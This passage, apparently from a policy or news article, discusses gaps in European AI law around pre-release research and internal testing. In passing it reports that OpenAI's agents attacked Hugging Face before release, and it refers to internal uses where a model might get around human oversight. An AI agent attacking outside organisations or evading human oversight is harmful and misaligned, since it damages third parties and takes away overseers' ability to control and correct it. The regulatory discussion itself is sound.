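European law is also less clear about the period before release. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face at this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company intends to comply with European and Californian law, covers some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. An AI developer in Europe can train a model and test it internally without asking for permission, unlike an American drug company planning its first human trial.
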